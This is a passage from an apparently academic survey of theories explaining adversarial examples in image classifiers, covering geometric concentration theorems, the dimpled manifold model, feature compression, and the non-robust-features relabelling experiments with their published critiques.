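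A more serious gap in the linear argument is that having many inputs helps the classifier as well as the attacker. Suppose that pandas and gibbons differed by 0.2 in every pixel value, in the direction of that pixel's weight. Their scores would then differ by 0.2 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 301, and a change of 5.9 would be harmless. A linear classifier is fragile only if the classes differ very little along its weights. Fawzi and colleagues' limits on robustness similarly apply to tasks in which the classes are hard to distinguish. The linear argument therefore explains why an attack is so much more effective than random noise, but not why a network relies on such slight differences when people can see much larger ones.

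Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks could resist small changes to an image. Unlike a linear model, a network with enough hidden units can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, but ordinary training doesn't require it to.

### Errors that are never far away

Other researchers looked for a cause that would affect any classifier, however it was trained. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task simple enough to analyse completely. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere each point lies on.

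A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A modified PGD attack, which projected each altered point back onto its original sphere so that its true class could not change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains why a small change is enough. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface ends about 11 degrees from the pole, and a random point on the globe is on average nearly 80 degrees from the cap. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends to within 6 degrees of the equator, and a random point is on average only about 6 degrees from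 the cap.

A cap is the arrangement of errors that keeps them farthest from everything else. Any other set of errors that covers the same share of the sphere is closer to the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to prove that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, with p at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

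where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values fall. The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. It assumes nothing about the network. To double the distance, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 100 would have to reduce it to about 1 in 600,000. When the researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the distances they measured were all close to the theoretical limit.

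A classifier that makes no errors on the spheres has no adversarial examples there, and one such classifier measures each point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that builds a robust classifier for this task from training points. Gilmer and colleagues also obtained a perfect solution from a small network that squares its inputs, when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points, 325 of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the range required for a perfect solution. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled for a random point and the network was almost always right. An attacker can search for the rare points where the errors do not cancel.

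In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the result far beyond spheres. A space of random points is concentrated if almost all the points lie close to any region that holds at least half of them. In such a space, a classifier with a fixed error rate, say 1%, is always vulnerable, because about half the points are close to the region of errors and almost all the rest are close to that half. Many standard distributions are concentrated, including high-dimensional bell curves and the even distribution over a cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated.

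Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube with d dimensions. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The images of class c follow a probability density that nowhere exceeds some number U. A density of 1 everywhere would mean that every possible grid of pixels was equally likely.
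- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube, including those that look like static.
- It gives the label c to at most half of the cube.

Draw a random image from class c. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels the image or gives some other label to a point within ℓ2 distance ε of it.

The proof starts from the fact that the points with labels other than c fill at least half of the cube. Extending any region that large by ε in every direction covers all but at most exp(−2πε²) / (2πε) of the cube. An image of class c is safe only if it lies in the uncovered part. Because the density is at most U, the fraction of the class's images in that part is at most U times the fraction of the cube it occupies.

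If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. For an image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is tiny compared with the distance of 388 between opposite corners of the cube.

### How much geometry explains in real images

The result depends heavily on U. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs of pandas are packed very densely into a tiny part of the cube. Even if the only restriction were that each value stayed within half its range, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528. The theorem would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 129, equivalent to changing every pixel by about a third of the full brightness range. Real photographs are much more restricted. For ℓ∞ attacks, which most experiments use, the basic version of the theorem gives no guarantee at a budget of 8/255 even when U = 1.

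Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the number of dimensions matters in itself by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that some classifier can resist ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on the original digits if and only if some classifier can resist perturbations of size bε on digits b times as wide. Since enlarging the images also multiplies their ℓ2 norm by b, the task is no harder. Ordinary training nevertheless produced much more fragile classifiers for the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the perturbation that a classifier could resist doubled when the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so poor training had caused the extra fragility.

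Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits (3,136 values each) with CIFAR-10 photographs of almost the same size (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spread over more of the cube and so have a lower U.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how concentrated real image data are. For a given error rate, they searched for the placement of errors that left the fewest images within reach of one. They drew boxes around dense clusters of similar images, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and counted the test images within the perturbation budget of that region. They compared the results with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and, for the ℓ2 norm, with another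 robust network.

| Data and budget | Ordinary errors, best region found | Errors under attack, best region found | Ordinary errors, robust network | Errors under attack, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack added about 40 percentage points to the network's error, of which at most 15 were unavoidable given the geometry of the data. The unavoidable part could be even smaller, because a better search might find a more favourable region. But on MNIST with the ℓ∞ norm, the robust network was close to the estimated limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

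Their estimate shows that a favourable region of errors exists, but not that any practical training method could produce a classifier with errors only there. The search may also put errors on images that any sensible classifier would get right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions where the correct labels are uncertain, which can only raise the estimated minimum. However, the CIFAR-10 network dates from 2017, and later networks are more robust, so some of the gap was clearly due to training.

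Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

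The geometric argument does apply to real networks in one case, when the experimenter supplies the randomness. Suppose an experimenter makes copies of a photograph by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel value, and a network misclassifies 1% of the copies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a theorem about such noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of an error. The noise itself has an ℓ2 length of about 39, so a typical noisy copy is about 170 times closer to an error than to the original photograph.

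For a given error rate in noise, this theorem shows that a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. The presence of nearby errors therefore does not show that the boundary has a strange shape. But the theorem applies to typical noisy pictures, not clean photographs. It also takes the network's error rate in noise as given, so it does not explain why the network misclassifies noisy pictures that people can still recognise.

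### The dimpled manifold

Photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that many researchers think of them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that small changes can fool a classifier because of where training places the boundary between classes relative to this surface.

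Shamir and colleagues trained a small network to separate red and blue patches arranged like a chessboard on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. The boundary it learned lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the red patches and rising slightly above the blue ones. The shortest way across it was therefore a tiny step straight up or down, off the sheet. Vertical walls along the edges of the patches would also have separated the colours, but crossing one would have meant moving across the sheet to the next patch.

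They propose that training has two phases. First, the boundary moves quickly from a random position to one close to the images, because each misclassified image pulls it nearer. Then it slowly develops shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. Training tests the network only on the sheet, so nothing stops the score from changing very steeply in directions that lead off it, and a steep score allows the dimples to stay shallow.

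This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small, since the boundary is close. It would also explain why they look like noise rather than the target class, since they lead away from the surface that contains real pictures of that class. Finally, it would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. The training makes the dimples deeper, which is harder to learn and forces sharper bends that may cut off some ordinary images.

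If the model is right, perturbations should point mostly off the manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They compared the length of each adversarial perturbation with the length of the part that lay along the manifold. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold and measured how much larger the perturbation then had to be.

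| Dataset | Whole perturbation ÷ part along the manifold | Same ratio for a random direction | Size of on-manifold attack relative to ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 times |

Attacks confined to directions off the manifold needed perturbations only 1% to 3% larger than those ordinary PGD needed. On-manifold attacks on the two smaller datasets changed the pictures in ways that made sense to people, for example by shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it more like a bird.

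These results fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the manifold has so few dimensions that almost any direction leads off it. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, on-manifold attacks would have to be about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as large as ordinary ones, and the measured ratios are similar or lower. The perturbations avoided the manifold more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. The evidence for two phases is also weak, because although the boundary on CIFAR-10 moved closer to the test images in the first few rounds of training, it was already close to them before training began.

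The concentric spheres dataset is a counterexample to the general idea that adversarial examples exist because they lie off the data manifold. The manifold in this dataset is known exactly, and Gilmer and colleagues found misclassified points on it, close to typical points.

Transfer is also a problem for the model, and Shamir and colleagues call it the main open question. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. But the model doesn't require two networks to have the same "up" direction, even if both have boundaries close to the images, so a step that crosses one network's boundary could easily move away from the other's. Shamir and colleagues hope that the shared shape of the manifold will explain why adversarial examples transfer.

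### Compressed features

Another group of theories concerns what a network uses to tell classes apart. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed that classifiers are fragile because they compress their input, so an attacker needs to change only the small part that affects the decision. Gao, Lu and colleagues turned this idea into theorems in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

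One objection to explanations based on the gap between random noise and the worst case is that nearly every classifier has such a gap, including very robust ones, so it cannot be what makes neural networks unusually fragile. An alternative is to compare a network's worst case with that of the best possible classifier.

In their simplest theorem, there are d training points, each with d values drawn from a standard bell curve, and each point is its own class. The network is linear and fits the data exactly, scoring 1 for the correct class of each training point and 0 for all the others. An attacker can change the network's answer with a perturbation no larger than some constant, however large d is. With high probability, any two training points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training point withstands any perturbation smaller than about half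 that distance. The network therefore has only about 1/√d of the robustness that is possible.

The network's score for class i is wᵢ · x, which must be 1 at the training point xᵢ and 0 at the other d − 1 training points. The weight vector wᵢ must therefore be at right angles to those other points, which leaves only one direction it can lie along. The point xᵢ has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction typically has a length of about 1. Removing this component lowers the score from 1 to 0, and a further change of similar size gives another class the highest score. With d = 10,000, the nearest-point classifier withstands perturbations of length up to about 71, while the network fails at a perturbation of a few units at most.

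For both classifiers in this example, random noise has to be about √d times as large as an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect, so the calculation in the linear explanation does not distinguish the robust classifier from the fragile one. The nearest-point classifier is also linear, because it chooses the class with the largest value of xᵢ · x − ½‖xᵢ‖², which is a weighted sum plus a constant. The fragile classifier's weakness comes from requiring scores of exactly 1 and 0. A linear network that ranked the classes correctly without meeting that requirement could be just as robust as the nearest-point classifier.

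The theorem also needs as many training points as dimensions. With 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, the component that the network can use would have a length of about 70, and most of the gap would disappear. Later theorems by Gao and colleagues address part of this objection by covering networks with more layers, nonlinear networks and data sets that grow exponentially with d. They defend the requirement of exact scores by arguing that the predictions match measurements on trained networks. According to the conference version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026), the match extends to networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This agreement supports the theory but does not rule out others that predict a similar degree of fragility. A shorter version from the same group has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression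 May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that compressible structure in a network's weights makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, even with adversarial training.

### Weak patterns that outnumber strong ones

Gao and colleagues start from an exact fit. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead follow the training process and ask which patterns a network learns when any of several would suffice.

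In their model, an image consists of many patches. Each class has two features, meaning two patterns in the data. One is a robust feature, u, such as the shape of a cat's ear. The other is a non-robust feature, v, such as a faint texture. Each patch contains one of the two, multiplied by a strength and mixed with random noise. The features of all the classes are at right angles to one another. Li and Li make two main assumptions:

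- Robust features are much stronger where they occur. A patch with u has strength α, a patch with v has strength β, and α is much larger than β. The strength β is about the same as the total length of the noise in a patch.
- Non-robust features are denser. If one raises every patch's strength to a power of at least 3 and adds up the results, the total for the patches with v is much larger than the total for those with u.

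The perturbation budget is also about the size of β, so an attacker can replace one class's faint texture with another's but can hardly change the ears.

Li and Li first show that a small convolutional network could fit the training data almost perfectly with weights that match either the u patterns or the v patterns. If the weights match the v patterns, the network fails on nearly every image under attack, but with the u patterns it withstands nearly every attack.

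They then prove that ordinary training, starting from small random weights, mainly learns v. For small inputs, the units in their network respond in proportion to the cube of the input. Early in training, how strongly a pattern changes the weights therefore depends on the sum of the cubed strengths of the patches that contain it, and by the second assumption this sum is larger for v. In adversarial training, the attack weakens the link between v and the correct label in the training images but leaves u reliable, so the network learns more of u and less of v. Li and Li found the same behavior in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

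The second assumption is demanding because it requires non-robust patches to far outnumber robust ones. The ratio must be more than 1,000 to 1 if a robust patch is 10 times as strong as a non-robust one, and more than 27 to 1 if it is 3 times as strong. The theorem also assumes that images contain patterns that are useful for classification but easy to reverse, and only experiments can settle whether real images do. If they do, the theorem explains why a network would rely on slight differences when larger ones are present, which the linear explanation did not.

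In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) also trace fragility to gradient descent, the standard training method, but describe a different fault. They argue that when several features could each help identify a class, training tends to average them instead of learning each one separately.

### Whether adversarial examples are avoidable

Only the theorems about high-dimensional geometry show that adversarial examples are unavoidable, and only under certain conditions. Gilmer and colleagues assumed that the classifier makes some errors on evenly spread data, and Shafahi and colleagues assumed that images are not too tightly clustered. The other theories allow for a robust classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks could represent one, Gao and colleagues compared networks with one, and Li and Li constructed one.

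People recognise the same photographs as networks but seem far less sensitive to the perturbations that mislead networks. Shafahi and colleagues' geometric theorem applies to human judgement too, because it covers any rule that gives every image a label. If photographs met its assumptions with a small enough U, nearly every picture of a panda could be changed slightly so that people would call it something else. This does not match people's experience, so photographs are probably too tightly clustered for the theorem to apply at small budgets, as the calculation with U also suggests.

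This reasoning is weaker against theorems that start from an error rate. Researchers usually define the correct label of an image as the one that people give it, so people's error rate is zero by definition, and the theorems do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Researchers also cannot run PGD on a person, because it would require the gradients of a brain, so people's apparent robustness could partly reflect the lack of an equally good attack.

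Even if robust classifiers exist, neural networks may be fragile by default, so that training has to overcome the fragility. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that untrained convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that in very wide random networks, a perturbation that changes the output must be at least of the order of 1/√n of the image's length, where n is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, 1/√n is about a quarter of one per cent. The fragility of a random network cannot come from patterns in training data, although that of a trained network might, because its weights depend on the data.

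## Training-data experiments on what the perturbations contain

To test whether real photographs contain the useful but easily reversed patterns that Li and Li's theorem assumes, researchers can alter the training images and check what a new network learns from them. In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found that a perturbation towards "deer" can contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer and help to identify them. On this account, the network has learned something true about the data that people do not notice. A "feature" in these experiments is a pattern in the data, not a direction in activation space.

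### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

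E[ inf over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0.

Suppose that an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂. x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. x₂ averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. After scaling, the usefulness of x₁ is 0.71 and that of x₂ is 0.89, so x₂ is the better predictor even though it is fainter. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.15 can lower these figures to 0.60 and −0.45, which means that x₂ then indicates the wrong class on average.

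If both values follow independent bell curves, the most accurate classifier uses the score x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses x₁ alone. However, the average image of each class is only 0.125 from its boundary, compared with 1 for the x₁ classifier. For problems of this general type, Ilyas and colleagues proved that an attacker does the least damage, for a fixed total variance, when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the data were more spread out than they are. This reduces the weight on directions in which the data vary little, such as x₂, and somewhat lowers the classifier's accuracy.

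Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. If photographs contain features like x₂, a network is likely to learn them.

### A training set restricted to robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose which ones to keep. They treated the activations that feed into the network's last layer, which is linear, as the features it uses. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they took another training image at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the first image, and gave the result the first image's label. In these new images, the features that the network uses predict the label about as well as before, while anything left over from the random starting image should be unrelated to the label.

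As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. Those pictures still looked like the random starting images, so most seemed mislabelled. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training and tested them on the original test images, with and without ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
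|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The same training method produced a robust accuracy of 4.5% or 48.2% depending on the training images, so the method cannot be the only cause of fragility. Networks of other designs gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the filtered training images merely encoded the first network's weights. Much of the robustness was still lost. At ε = 0.25 the network scored 62.5% on new images that had gone through the same filter, so part of the loss comes from the difference between filtered and natural images.

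### Pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then built training sets in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predict the label:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
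3. Use 100 steps of targeted PGD to perturb the image so that the network assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine broad classes.

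| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories are dogs, so a network that always predicted "dog" could score about 58%. Training on either relabelled set would not lead a network to do this, though, because "dog" is not the most common label in either.

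The argument from these scores goes as follows:

- In the next-class set, everything a person would use to recognise the pictures points to the wrong answer. All the pictures labelled "deer" show cats.
- The only thing those pictures have in common with real deer, as far as the first network is concerned, is the perturbation.
- The new network often recognises real deer in unaltered pictures, which contain no perturbation.
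- It must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in ordinary pictures of deer.

If the perturbations had instead exploited quirks of the first network that have nothing to do with deer, the new network would have learned to detect those quirks, which would not have helped it classify unaltered pictures.

When faint patterns and visible content suggested different labels for a test image, the network trained on the next-class set relied more on the faint patterns. It gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and only 16.2% the next class, which is the label it would have given if it had learned from the visible content of its training pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Those perturbations lacked the faint patterns that an ordinary network uses,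 so the new network learned the visible ones.

The experiment does not identify the patterns. But if a network recognises deer partly by patterns that people cannot see, an explanation in terms of legs and antlers leaves out part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both faithful to it and meaningful to people, and that this has to be fixed during training.

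### Why the perturbations work on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST digits. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this, because both halves contain the same faint patterns and both networks can learn them. A perturbation that reverses a pattern will affect any network that relies on it. The dimpled manifold model did not explain why two networks would be vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction.

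To test the prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. A design that readily learns the patterns ResNet-50 uses should do well on the unaltered test images, and an ordinary network of that design should be vulnerable to adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. More adversarial examples did transfer to the designs that scored higher. With only five designs, this evidence is suggestive, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both the test score and the transfer rate.

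### Robust features that leak into the labels

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, several with new experiments, and replies from the original team. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned whether the random-target set isolates non-robust features.

If a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, it averages zero across pictures randomly labelled "cat", because half of them show cats and half show dogs. If the attacker can shift the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label, it becomes +1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, which average 0.1. The change is too small to alter what anyone sees, but a network could learn from it that high values mean "cat".

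Goh measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, and 6.8% after training on the next-class set. Goh compares the 23.5% with an original accuracy of 88%, but 88% matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The published CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the original accuracy than Goh's comment suggests. More complex robust features might also leak more.

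The next-class set largely avoids the problem. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, the feature in the example equals −0.9 after the perturbation and still points to the wrong class. Goh's 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, is consistent with this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they designed the next-class set for this reason. Its 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

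Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one, since its training labels are the old network's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They argue that any features it copies must be useful on ordinary images, because otherwise it would not classify those images accurately.

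### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples for which the relabelling experiment fails. The attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the true class. The fᵢ are ten more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The altered picture has to fool f while the other ten still classify it correctly.

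Nakkiran made adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 with this attack and with ordinary PGD, then trained new networks on next-class sets built from each.

| | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Nakkiran, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | Nakkiran, ℓ2 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After relabelling: test images given the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
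| After relabelling: test images given the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to label images that look like cats as "deer", as a person trained on them would. The perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but they contained no usable information about deer.

This test has one possible flaw. The attack also makes the other ten networks more confident of the true class, so it may add faint cat patterns to pictures of cats. These would strengthen the link between cats and the label "deer" and could hide any deer patterns. Nakkiran's result held, however, when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated the test with random targets, where extra evidence of the true class does not help predict the assigned label. The new network scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing,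 compared with 62.0% when they used ordinary PGD.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the original next-class experiment and obtained 33.4%. Nakkiran's PGD figures were 23.7% and 33.2%, so several repetitions have reproduced the basic finding, though with lower scores than the original 43.7%. The preference for faint patterns over visible ones is less well supported, because in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version the new network predicted the next class more often than the correct one.

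Nakkiran also constructed a task in which every useful pattern is hard to reverse. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed the network's answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

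Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They note that Nakkiran's adversarial examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their own explanation of transfer predicts. They also point out that the data still matter for networks trained on the black and white images, because these networks become fragile only when there are wrong labels to memorise.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature caused a separate dispute. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because by that definition every dataset has non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), another comment by Goh, shows that adding a large multiple of a faint, meaningless pattern to a robust feature can produce a non-robust one. The sum still predicts the label because of the robust part, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the meaningless part. Engstrom and colleagues agree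 that the definition allows such mixtures, but reply that these mixtures would not produce their results, because a perturbation would change only the meaningless part and a network trained on the next-class set would learn the wrong labels from the robust part.

### Some adversarial examples or all of them

The relabelling experiments support the claim that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class in ordinary images. But Nakkiran's adversarial examples show that not all adversarial vulnerability comes from such patterns.

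The original paper encouraged the confusion by calling vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", though a footnote allows for other causes. In the Distill discussion, the team said it was not claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they come purely from the dataset. It argued only that fixing a network's bugs will not make it robust as long as it also relies on non-robust features.

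According to Crawford and colleagues, the perturbation budget affects how common each kind is. They attacked a network with PGD, then showed the original and altered pictures to four copies of it trained from different random starting weights. They divided the change in the copies' average output by the typical difference in that output between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled only the network under attack, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. It includes sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

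| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when the perturbation budget was very small, but almost none were when it was larger. SAM reduced the number of bugs, but the perturbation needed to change the features that the copies shared stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The two weaknesses are therefore at least partly separate, since a training method can reduce one without reducing the other.

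These percentages cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds, which are not all the ones that exist. With perturbations limited to 8/255, ordinary PGD produced hardly any bugs, but Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of pictures. A defence that removed every non-robust feature could therefore leave a network just as easy to fool.

The score also assumes that a perturbation that fools all the copies must involve patterns in the data, but copies with the same design might instead share a weakness that comes from the design. Crawford and colleagues offer some independent support for their reading. When they flipped, cropped or slightly rotated ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the target label, as one would expect of real features, while 85.7% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label. Fragility might also come from the way networks store features,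 as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes.

### Networks that learn without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a pattern should count as a real feature only if it is useful under several learning methods. They tested three self-supervised methods, which train a network on images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to different versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

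Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets the way Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained a network on each dataset with each learning method they were comparing. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any learning method was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with ordinary supervised learning and 0.14 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method.

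The experiment shows that self-supervised networks make little use of these patterns, but the patterns may still predict the class. Representing a change of two or three brightness levels barely improves a network's reconstruction of a picture, so a network trained on reconstruction mostly represents the visible content, which has no relation to the label in the non-robust dataset. The patterns also came from a supervised network, which gave supervised learning an advantage. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network instead, contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy with them and supervised learning only 18.7%. Each method apparently learns different faint patterns.

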